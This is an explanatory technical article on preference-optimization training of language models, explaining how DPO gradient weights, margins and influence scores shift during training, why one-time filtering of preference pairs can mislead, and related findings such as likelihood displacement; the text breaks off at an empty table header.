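# How the usefulness of preference pairs changes during training, and why filtering them once can mislead

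## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and three meanings of "useful"

Preference optimization is a late stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By then, a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Developers then train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labelled, so that it favours the better kind. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the effect as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

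A common form of this training uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Because the model changes with every update, it may learn a lot from a pair early on and almost nothing from the same pair later. Anyone filtering out the less useful pairs therefore has to decide when to judge usefulness and how to measure it.

### One pair, and where pairs come from

In one of Lambert's examples, a user writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another says that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run and choosing the one or two points the audience should remember. If an annotator prefers the second, warmer reply, it becomes the chosen response and the first becomes the rejected response. Together with the prompt, they form a preference pair. The label is only comparative, so the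 chosen response could still be poor.

Human annotators supplied many of the early labels. In Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023), annotators picked one of two model outputs and then rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Language models can also judge responses. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes datasets in which people or a model such as GPT-4 score several responses to each prompt; earlier work turned these scores into pairs by matching the best response with a random one from the rest.

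In mathematics, a program can check the final answer. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, started with 3,000 existing pairs and kept 1,659 after removing repeated questions and pairs whose two responses gave the same final answer. They then had a small reasoning model attempt 5,000 further problems and used its 2,475 wrong attempts as rejected responses, for a total of 4,134 pairs. The program checks only the final answer, so a chosen solution may still contain bad reasoning. Because a separate model wrote the wrong attempts, they may be mistakes that the model being trained would rarely make. Such pairs are called off-policy, meaning that another model, or an earlier state of the same model, wrote the responses.

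### The DPO loss and its gradient

The policy is the language model under training, in its current state. The reference model is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from just before preference training, and is the baseline for measuring how the policy has changed.

The older way to learn from preferences has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model that predicts which responses people like. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A number called β sets the size of that penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model and has become a standard choice.

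Their derivation starts from a known result. The best policy under the penalty takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the prompt term cancels. The difference that remains is the margin, m:

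m = β [log π(c|x) − log π_ref(c|x)] − β [log π(r|x) − log π_ref(r|x)]

Here x is the prompt, c the chosen response and r the rejected one. π(c|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole chosen response given the prompt, and π_ref(c|x) is the reference model's probability for the same text. The margin is positive when the policy has raised the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than it has raised the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is then

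loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how choices follow from scores. Under this model, σ(m) is the probability, according to the policy, that the chosen response wins the comparison. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by raising the margins.

The gradient shows what a single pair does to the model:

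∇loss = −β (1 − σ(m)) [∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(r|x)]

The symbol ∇ gives the direction in the model's parameters along which a quantity rises fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which cancels the leading minus sign, so the step makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The bracket gives the direction of the step, and the factor in front is a single number that scales it. The gradient weight, 1 − σ(m), is the part of that factor that varies from pair to pair. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

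Suppose β is 0.1, the default setting of Wu and colleagues, and the policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected response about a twentieth. The logarithms of these ratios are roughly 2 and −3, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. σ(m) is then about 0.62, and the gradient weight is about 0.38. At the first step, the policy and reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a gradient weight of exactly one half.

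Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), proposed by Chen and colleagues, scores each response separately by passing its β-scaled log-ratio through its own σ. One term pushes the chosen response up, and a half-strength term pushes both responses down. DPO, by contrast, constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so the chosen response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. This difference matters when reading Wu and colleagues, who train with NCA but measure a pair's usefulness by a DPO-style margin.

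### Three things "useful" can mean

People who write about valuable preference data often have different quantities in mind, and the quantities can disagree about the same pair.

One meaning is **update size**, how far a training step on this pair would move the model now. It is the gradient weight times β times the length of the bracketed difference. Computing the gradient weight alone takes only a forward pass (running the models over the text without computing gradients), and it often stands in for the full size, but two pairs with equal weights can have bracketed differences of very different lengths. Update size also doesn't measure whether the step is a good one, since a pair with its labels swapped can produce a large update.

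The quality of the responses doesn't directly enter the gradient weight either. The margin compares the policy with the reference model, so a pair of mediocre responses can carry the same weight as a pair with an excellent chosen response. But quality still affects the trained model. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that improving the chosen responses while holding the rejected ones fixed consistently improved DPO results. Varying the rejected responses while holding the chosen ones fixed made little difference.

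Another meaning is **held-out gain**, which is whether a step on this pair, taken now, would lower the loss on pairs kept out of training. This does take direction into account. One can measure it directly by taking the step and checking the held-out loss. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing model behaviour back to training data, uses a similar test on ordinary text. It gives the model one additional training step on the examples a method ranks highest, then checks whether the target text becomes more probable. Influence scores estimate the same sort of effect from the agreement of gradients, without taking the step. Either way, the result applies only to one step from one state of the model, and its reliability depends on the quality of the held-out pairs.

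The remaining meaning is **whole-run value**, which is whether the final model is better because this pair was in the training set. Its standard definition is the leave-one-out effect, the difference in held-out performance between a model trained on the full set and one trained on everything except this pair.

A curator, the person deciding which pairs go into training, wants to know a pair's whole-run value, because people will use only the final model. An improvement at one training step is weak evidence of that value, because other pairs might have taught the model the same thing. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early training text about quantum computing. The text keeps less of its influence on the final model if many similar texts follow than if it remains one of the few on the subject.

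The same paper shows that even whole-run value depends on timing, so identical texts can have different values at different points in a run. Wang and colleagues use a narrower version of leave-one-out, which removes an example from the one training step where it appears, leaves every other step's data and order unchanged, and compares the final losses. For Pythia-410M, a small language model that they trained on general text, they estimate that influence was high in a very brief opening phase, low for a long stretch, and gradually rising towards the end. These estimates are approximate and cover ordinary text rather than preference pairs, but the definition applies directly to pairs, so a pair's value has to be given for a particular point in training.

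### Why whole-run value is rarely measured

Exact leave-one-out effects are hard to measure because they require so much retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that one model must be trained without each pair, plus one on all the pairs. For the 4,134 pairs of Wu and colleagues, that would be 4,135 training runs. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its data, calls leave-one-out evaluation "prohibitively expensive".

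One training run per pair would not be enough either, because random factors such as the order of the data can easily hide the effect of removing one example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the true effect as an average over many runs.

*LoRIF* measured the value of individual training examples by retraining a model without them. The model was GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards, and the training set was 1,024 passages of text. The researchers picked 50 passages at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages. Measuring the value of 50 examples therefore took 2,550 training runs. The same protocol would take more than 200,000 runs for all 4,134 preference pairs.

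They then used Spearman correlation to check how well estimates that need less compute reproduce the true effects. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. It depends only on rank, not on the size of the scores, so it can compare measures on different scales, or one measure at two points in training.

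The two gradient-based estimates in the experiment had average correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects, which is well above chance but far too low to rank individual examples reliably. The experiment did not test preference pairs, but there is no obvious reason to expect higher correlations for them, since their labels are often a matter of taste.

Weak agreement on single examples can still support decisions about large groups. In a separate test on the full corpus of about 230,000 text blocks, *LoRIF* removed the quarter of the data that its method ranked as most helpful for a given passage, then retrained the model. Perplexity on that passage (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) rose by 13.1 on average. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter lowered it by 4.2, even though the model then trained for fewer steps. The test covered only ten passages and ranked the data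 separately for each, which is easier than finding one ranking that serves a model's general behaviour.

Evaluation by retraining now takes less compute. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reproduces a standard retraining-based score at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings. That helps researchers who compare estimation methods on small models, but retraining a large model to judge each of several thousand pairs separately is still impractical.

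Researchers can feasibly retrain on whole groups of pairs. Zhang and colleagues used their selection rule to split the training pairs, then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, with DPO three times: on the full set, on the 64% of pairs that the rule kept, and on the pairs it dropped. A language model judged each result against the model from before preference training. On one test set, the win rates were 77.6% for the full data, 84.0% for the kept pairs and 64.3% for the dropped pairs. The dropped group was also smaller than the kept group, which may partly explain its low win rate. These win rates measure whole-run value for groups, not individual pairs, so the kept group may well contain pairs that did harm, and the dropped group pairs that would have helped.

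### Scoring once or scoring again

A one-time filter scores every pair once, and the policy trains only on the pairs the filter keeps. The scores can come from outside the policy, as in some baselines that Zhang and colleagues test, which use GPT-4 scores or a separate reward model. They can also come from the policy itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' own rule. They first train the model briefly on the data, a step known as warm-up, then score the pairs with the resulting model and fix the selection for the rest of training.

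Re-scoring means scoring existing pairs again during training, using the current policy. Wu and colleagues do this at intervals and call it "on-policy selection", which can be confused with on-policy training, where the policy writes new responses. Re-scoring leaves the texts and labels the same and changes only which pairs are selected for updates.

A ranking of pairs by GPT-4 scores stays the same as the policy changes, but a ranking by update size or held-out gain can change, because both depend on the policy's parameters. Anyone filtering by either measure must therefore choose which state of the policy to score with. The starting policy is the most convenient, but when it is also the reference model, all margins are zero and every pair has the same gradient weight. The finished policy is available only after training, too late to filter the data for that run.

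## How a pair's own margin sets the size of its update

Once the policy moves away from the reference model, the margins are no longer equal. Each pair's gradient weight is 1 − σ(m), where m is its margin, so the weight shrinks as the margin grows. Training that raises a pair's margin therefore makes later updates from that pair smaller.

### From the first step to saturation

| Margin m | σ(m) | Gradient weight 1 − σ(m) | DPO loss |
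|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair that starts at margin 0 has a weight of 0.5 in its first update. As the policy learns the pair, the weight falls to about 0.12 at margin 2 and about 0.018 at margin 4. By then the pair is saturated, meaning the policy already favours the chosen response by such a wide margin that another step on the pair changes almost nothing. Saturation has no sharp threshold, because the weight falls gradually and never reaches exactly zero.

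A pair's margin can also become negative, which means the policy has moved towards the rejected response since training began. At a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. The weight can't exceed 1, so it can at most double from its starting value, but it can fall almost to zero.

The slowdown follows from the gradient. Write G for the bracketed difference in the DPO gradient, ∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(r|x), and η for the learning rate, which scales every step. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair raises that pair's margin by about

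η β² ‖G‖² (1 − σ(m)).

One factor of β comes from the gradient and the other from the definition of the margin. If η and the length of G stay constant, going from margin 0 to margin m takes roughly (m + e^m − 1) / k steps, where k is η β² ‖G‖². With k = 0.1, the pair reaches margin 2 after about 84 steps and margin 4 only after about 576. In real training, updates on many other pairs also move this margin, but the calculation includes only the effect of the pair's own updates.

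Doubling the learning rate halves these step counts. Doubling β would cut them to a quarter under plain gradient descent, but the reduction is usually smaller in practice because common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which cancels much of one factor of β.

β also sets how far the policy must move before a pair saturates. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the log-probability gap between the two responses has shifted by 20 in favour of the chosen one. That sounds enormous, since e^20 is almost 500 million, but responses are long. If each has 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), it's enough for every token of the chosen response to become about 5% more probable and every token of the rejected one about 5% less. At β = 0.01 the gap would have to shift by 200, and at β = 10 by only 0.2. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your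 Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, make the same point: a lower β keeps the gradient weights closer to one half.

A checkpoint's step number is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs have saturated. After 150 steps, most of the easy pairs may have saturated in one run, while another run with a lower β or learning rate has barely separated the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

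### Why no margin-based score can rank the pairs before training

When the reference model is a copy of the starting policy, every margin is zero at step zero, because both log-ratios are log 1. This holds whatever the responses contain, even for pairs with swapped labels. Any score that depends only on the margin therefore gives every pair the same value at that step.

Sorting software will still order the pairs, but the order will reflect their position in the file or rounding errors in the log-probabilities, so a curator who keeps the "top half" will get an arbitrary half.

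A score that combines the margin with another quantity can fail less visibly. To select pairs, Wu and colleagues compute one term for each response from its β-scaled log-ratio, add the two terms, and divide by the total number of tokens. If the reference model is the starting policy, the sum at step zero is the same for every pair, so the score would rank the pairs only by length, shortest first. Their method scores pairs again during training, so this could only affect a selection made before the first update. A one-time filter that used the score at step zero would select the whole dataset by length.

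Pairs already differ at step zero in the length of G, influence scores and outside quality ratings, and after a short warm-up their margins differ too. If the reference model is not the model that training starts from, the margins differ from the start, but they partly measure how the two models differed before any preference training.

### Losses without a reference model

Some preference losses drop the reference model, and their scores differ between pairs immediately. The best-known is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in *SimPO* (2024). In place of the margin it uses

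s = (β/|c|) log π(c|x) − (β/|r|) log π(r|x) − γ,

where |c| and |r| are the lengths of the responses in tokens and γ is a fixed target for the chosen response's lead. The gradient weight becomes 1 − σ(s), as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes out. Nothing in s cancels at step zero.

When β = 2 and γ = 1, suppose the starting policy gives one pair's chosen response an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and its rejected response −1.5. Then s = −2 + 3 − 1 = 0, and the weight is 0.5. In another pair, the averages are −1.6 for the chosen response and −1.1 for the rejected one, so s = −2 and the weight is 0.88. A filter could rank these two pairs before any training.

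In the pair with weight 0.5, the chosen response already leads by γ/β, here 0.5 per token, and SimPO still pushes it at half strength. Beyond that lead, the push fades gradually, as it does in DPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which links this push to overconfident errors in trained models, describes it as persisting until the lead reaches γ/β, but the formula has no cutoff there.

The spread of initial scores probably depends on where the responses came from. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) measured how strongly a reference model favoured one response over the other in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. When the same model had regenerated the responses, the differences varied less and averaged closer to zero than with the original responses from other models. Under a loss like SimPO, the two responses in an off-policy pair should therefore be easier to tell apart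 at the start, although SimPO also divides by length, which may change this.

A ranking computed at step zero still reflects the starting policy. Because s changes with every update, a SimPO filter can also go out of date.

### Four pairs at two checkpoints

A small invented example shows how quickly rankings can change under DPO. Pairs A, B, C and D have the following margins at an early checkpoint and a later one:

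| Pair | Early margin | Early weight | Early rank | Later margin | Later weight | Later rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.475 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.119 | 4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.426 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.401 | 2 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.525 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.622 | 1 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.500 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.269 | 3 |

The pairs' order by gradient weight changes from C, D, A, B to C, B, D, A. The changes in rank are 1 for A, 2 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D, and their squares add up to 6. For n items without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which for these four pairs is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Ranking by DPO loss would give the same result, because the loss and the gradient weight both fall as the margin rises.

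Suppose a filter keeps the top half of the pairs. It keeps C and D at the early checkpoint, and C and B at the later one. The two selections share one pair, which is the average overlap between two random halves of four pairs. So even with a correlation of 0.4, the early selection can match the later one no better than chance, though four pairs are too few to establish a general rule. On real pairs, Wu and colleagues report a correlation below 0.5 between early and late checkpoints.

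Pair B moves from last place to second even though its weight falls slightly, from 0.426 to 0.401. Its rank rises because the weights of A and D fall much further. A pair's rank can therefore change a lot even when the policy has learned almost nothing new about it.

The early ranking was also fragile. Its weights all lie between 0.43 and 0.53, and a shift of just over 0.1 in one margin would have been enough to swap D and A. Soon after step zero, the pairs are still almost tied, so chance details such as which pairs came up in the first batches can decide the order.

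At the later checkpoint, the four weights add up to 1.41. C and D, the pairs the early filter keeps, account for 63% of that total, while the two pairs with the largest weights, C and B, account for 73%. The early choice therefore loses some update size, but far from all of it. This comparison assumes that training used all four pairs up to the later checkpoint. If the filter had removed A and B early on, all four margins would have developed differently.

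### Replacing the reference model in mid-training

The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so replacing that model changes every margin at once. If a developer copies the current policy into the reference model, all log-ratios return to zero and all gradient weights to one half. In the example, doing this at the later checkpoint would raise A's weight from 0.119 to 0.5 and lower C's from 0.622 to 0.5, although the policy would not change. Saturation therefore depends on both the policy and the reference model, and a filter that discarded A as saturated would have removed a pair that could produce large updates again after the replacement.

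Gorbatovski and colleagues tested such replacements in their method, TR-DPO. In a "hard" update, they copy the policy into the reference model every τ steps. In a "soft" update, they average the two models' parameters after each step, giving the policy a weight of α. At the α values they favour, 0.6 to 0.8, the reference model should trail the policy by less than one step's worth of movement, so the pairs' weights stay close to one half. They wanted to address a side effect of ordinary DPO, in which both responses in a pair often lose probability and unrelated text gains it. They suspected that saturation makes this hard to reverse.

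In their main test, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on UltraFeedback and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. After a correction for answer length, the win rate was 18.2% with ordinary DPO, 27.7% with a hard update every 32 steps, and 27.3% with soft updates. For a model that had already been through instruction training, hard updates raised the win rate less, from 40.3% to 42.8%, and made no difference on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard.

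The gain for the base model is large, but some of it may come from the experimental set-up. The researchers took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper, whose set-up they copied, instead of retraining the baseline. They also tried five replacement intervals on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and 27.7% is the best of the five scores. The lowest was 20.3%, still two points above ordinary DPO.

Replacing the reference model too often can do harm. When TR-DPO replaced it every 64 steps while training Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred ordinary DPO in 51.0% of comparisons and TR-DPO in 29.6%. With an interval of 1,024 steps, which allows one replacement in a run of about 1,250 steps, TR-DPO won 42.8% to 34.6%. On Llama 3, intervals shorter than 16 steps made training unstable. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference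 Optimization* (2025) updates the reference model only when the policy has drifted past a threshold, instead of at fixed intervals.

Some theory also suggests why replacing the reference model might help. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a basic reinforcement-learning method can drive the probability of the best responses to near zero while average reward rises, even with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Repeatedly resetting the reference model mitigates the problem. But in their setting the policy generates new responses throughout training, so the proof doesn't apply to DPO on fixed pairs.

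Right after a hard update, all margin-based scores are tied, as they were at step zero, so they can't be used to rank pairs. Later margins measure only what has changed since the replacement.

### Why the pairs can reshuffle while few responses change places

An older result seems at first to contradict this movement. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues (a different team from the one behind NCA) trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. They checked whether the policy gave the chosen response in each pair a higher total probability than the rejected one.

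In a Pythia run, the loss fell steadily. Yet among 1,000 training pairs tracked through the run, fewer than 10% of those the reference model had ranked incorrectly had switched to the correct order by the time validation loss was lowest. The result comes from a single dataset and models that are small by current standards, so the exact share may not hold elsewhere.

Let h be the rejected response's head start, log π_ref(r|x) − log π_ref(c|x). Rearranging the formula for the margin shows that the policy puts the chosen response first exactly when m is at least βh. The paper states the same condition as a ceiling on the loss. With β = 0.1 and a head start of 30, the margin has to reach 3, where the gradient weight is down to 0.05. With a head start of 60, it has to reach 6, where the weight is 0.002, so the updates become very small long before the order changes. Such head starts are common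 with long responses, because a response's total log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The pairs that Chen and colleagues identify as hard to learn are much longer than the easy ones.

If the rejected response starts 30 ahead in each of the four example pairs, it is still ahead in all of them at the later checkpoint, by 10 in A, 26 in B, 35 in C and 20 in D. The ranking between pairs has nevertheless changed enough to lower the Spearman correlation to 0.4. That ranking depends only on how far each pair has moved since the start, while the order within a pair also depends on where it began.

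So when we say that the policy "orders correctly" a saturated pair, we mean the order given by the margin. Pair A is close to saturated, even though the policy still assigns a far higher probability to its rejected response. With SimPO, by contrast, the reward ranks responses by their length-normalized probability, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes, so a pair can saturate only after the chosen response has the higher length-normalized probability.

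Chen and colleagues' evidence doesn't support treating correct ordering as a goal in itself, which would mean keeping pairs like A until their responses switch order. Early in DPO training, the share of correctly ordered pairs and the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference model, the share kept rising while the win rate fell.

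## How training on other pairs changes what a pair teaches

A language model computes the probability of every response from the same parameters, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs. A pair's usefulness can therefore change during steps that don't include it.

Suppose the policy takes a small step of plain gradient descent on pair i. The margin of another pair j then changes by about

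η β² (1 − σ(m_i)) ⟨G_i, G_j⟩.

As before, G is the difference between the log-probability gradients of a pair's two responses, and η is the learning rate. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The inner product is positive when two pairs push the parameters in broadly the same direction, negative when they push in opposing directions, and zero when they push in perpendicular directions. If i and j are the same pair, the formula reduces to the earlier one for a pair's effect on its own margin.

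In one pass over 5,000 pairs, each pair contributes to one update and the other 4,999 contribute to the rest. If many of those pairs agree with it even weakly, their updates could together move its margin further than its own update does.

### The influence score

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of inner product to estimate whether a step on a pair would lower the loss on held-out pairs. For DPO, their influence score is

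influence = β (1 − σ(m)) ⟨G, H⟩, where H = (β/n) Σ (1 − σ(m_i)) G_i.

The held-out direction, H, is the average of the directions of the n held-out pairs, each scaled by its gradient weight. A small step on a training pair should lower the held-out loss if the pair's score is positive and raise it if the score is negative.

The score comes from influence functions, a standard way to approximate leave-one-out effects. The full formula includes the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Inverting that matrix is impractical for a large model, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves only the inner product of two gradients.

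All three factors in the score depend on the current policy. The gradient weight changes with the pair's margin. The pair's direction, G, changes because the gradients depend on the parameters. The held-out direction, H, changes for the same reason, and also because the policy learns what most held-out pairs have in common. The weights of those pairs then fall, so the pairs it hasn't learned make up more of H.

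β and the gradient weight are always positive, so a pair's own saturation can bring its score close to zero but can't make it negative. For a pair to go from helpful to harmful, the inner product has to change sign.

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues show how much the inner product matters. They trained small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for five epochs (full passes over the data) and computed influence scores after each epoch. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the Pearson correlation between margin and influence, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.67 early in training. The positive sign is surprising because a larger margin means a smaller gradient weight. Pairs with large margins must have agreed with the held-out direction strongly enough to make up for their smaller weight. A likely reason is that updates on many similar pairs had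 raised their margins, and the held-out pairs came from the same dataset.

By the fifth epoch, the correlation had fallen to 0.06. The margin is quicker to compute than influence and was a fair guide to it early on, but it was almost no guide later. Computing the exact influence scores once for the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a data-centre GPU. A high score also isn't enough reason to keep a pair, since Zhang and colleagues got their best results from pairs with middling scores.

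### A pair whose score changes sign

A model with two parameters is enough to show a sign change. The first parameter makes responses more polite, and the second makes them more detailed. We set β to 1, start both parameters at zero, and assume that each pair's direction stays fixed.

The chosen response is more polite in one of the two held-out pairs, which has direction (2, 0), and more detailed in the other, which has direction (0, 2). Both pairs start with a gradient weight of one half, so H starts at (0.5, 0.5).

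The training set has three pairs. Pair A rewards politeness, with direction (2, 0). Pair B also rewards politeness, but its chosen response is somewhat less detailed than the rejected one, so its direction is (2, −1). Pair C rewards detail, with direction (0, 2). B's initial score is 0.5 × (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) = 0.25, so a step on B should help, because the gain in politeness outweighs the loss of detail.

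Now the policy trains on A alone until A's margin reaches 2, which moves the parameters to (1, 0). The held-out politeness pair also reaches margin 2, so its weight falls to 0.119. The held-out detail pair keeps its weight of 0.5, so H turns to (0.119, 0.5).

| Pair | Direction | Score at the start | Score after training on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| B | (2, −1) | 0.25 | −0.03 |
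| C | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B's score is now 0.119 × (2 × 0.119 − 1 × 0.5), or about −0.03. B's text and labels haven't changed, and the policy has never trained on B. But the policy is now polite enough for the held-out pairs, so another step on B would mostly reduce detail. B's score becomes negative when A's margin passes about 1.1, well before A has saturated.

If the policy then learns detail from C until its parameters reach (1, 1), B's score rises to about +0.03. A curator who discarded B after the training on A would have removed a pair that later became mildly helpful again.

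The result also depends on the held-out set. If the set contained only the politeness pair, B's score would shrink but stay positive. In a real network, the directions of the pairs also change, so a score's sign can change in ways this example leaves out.

### Why a near-duplicate is worth less

Suppose the training set also contains A′, a near-duplicate of A with the same direction. Before training, both have a score of 0.50. After the policy has learned A, the score of A′ is 0.03, because training on A has raised the margin of A′ as much as the margin of A.

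A filter that scores every pair at the start and keeps the top two might choose A and A′ over C, which has the same initial score. The policy would then get the lesson about politeness twice and miss the one about detail. Each score correctly describes the effect of one step from the starting policy, but adding the scores of A and A′ overstates what the two pairs can teach together.

Leave-one-out values have the opposite problem and can make both pairs look worthless. Removing only A changes little because A′ teaches the same thing, and vice versa, but if both were removed, the model would not learn what they teach. To decide whether to keep one of them, a curator needs to compare the pairs with each other as well as score them separately.

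By the formula, any two pairs with similar directions are partly redundant, even if their prompts are unrelated and neither copies the other's text. How much redundancy a real preference dataset contains has to be measured separately.

Repeating a comparison can still be useful when labels are uncertain. If a second annotator prefers the response that the first rejected, the two pairs push the margin in opposite directions and cancel out when it is zero. Without the second label, training would keep raising the margin based on one person's opinion.

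### How the chosen response can lose probability

Suppose that, relative to the reference model, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 25. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2. The gradient weight has dropped to 0.12, as it would for a well-learned pair, even though the chosen response is now less than 1% as probable as under the reference model.

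Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a gradient step raises a response's probability when the response wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the policy predicts. A response that appears only as the chosen one wins 100% of its comparisons, and the policy always predicts less than 100%, so it seems that every step should raise the response's probability.

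The theorem covers only a response's own comparisons, not the effects of training on other responses. Kim and colleagues tested those effects experimentally. After one training step on a dataset with a single pair, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable. The probability of an unrelated response barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less probable.

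They attribute this partly to similarity between responses. If a chosen response in one pair resembles a rejected response in another, the step that lowers the rejected response's probability can lower the chosen one's too. A partial explanation is about as much as the experiment supports, because it shows that the effect appears when there are more pairs but doesn't trace each loss to a particular similar response.

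But displacement can happen even when a model trains on only one pair. Razin and colleagues trained three models, using a single prompt in each run and responses one token long. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The chosen response lost probability in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

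This is compatible with the single-pair result of Kim and colleagues. They looked at one step, while Razin and colleagues report the largest drop over a whole run. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses within a pair. The policy lowers the probability of "Never" by moving away from features that "No" shares, which can make "Yes" more likely. In ordinary training, similarity within a pair and similarity across pairs can both contribute to the effect.

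In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations in the model largely prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen responses.

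A large margin means that the policy has separated the two responses, but not necessarily that it has become more likely to write the better one. A filter that uses only the gradient weight treats the pair as saturated whether or not it has.

### When the policy moves away from the dataset

A pair's usefulness also changes because training updates the policy while the responses in the dataset stay the same. Even responses that the policy generated before training become off-policy as the policy changes.

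DPO compares only the responses in the dataset. Kim and colleagues show that one can start with any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, multiply the probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt by the same small factor, and spread the remaining probability over other text in any way. The loss stays exactly the same because the common factor cancels in every margin. Two policies can therefore fit the pairs equally well and behave very differently in use.

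A related theorem by Pan and colleagues states that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Real networks don't follow this strictly, since the similar response in the experiment by Kim and colleagues gained probability. But the further the policy's own answers are from those in the dataset, the more training has to rely on such indirect effects to change them. A step may then mainly lower the probability of a rejected response that the policy would hardly ever have written.

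*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how the value of different kinds of pairs changes between two rounds of training. The tests used three models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive post-training; Zephyr-7B, which had only learned to imitate example answers; and Phi-2, a smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters. The off-policy pairs used responses from UltraFeedback, and the on-policy pairs used responses that the model in training gave to the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds, so differences between annotators couldn't explain the results.

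Each model went through all four sequences: off-policy pairs twice, on-policy pairs twice, and each kind followed by the other. The table shows how much each round changed the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

| Model | State before the round | Gain from off-policy pairs | Gain from on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
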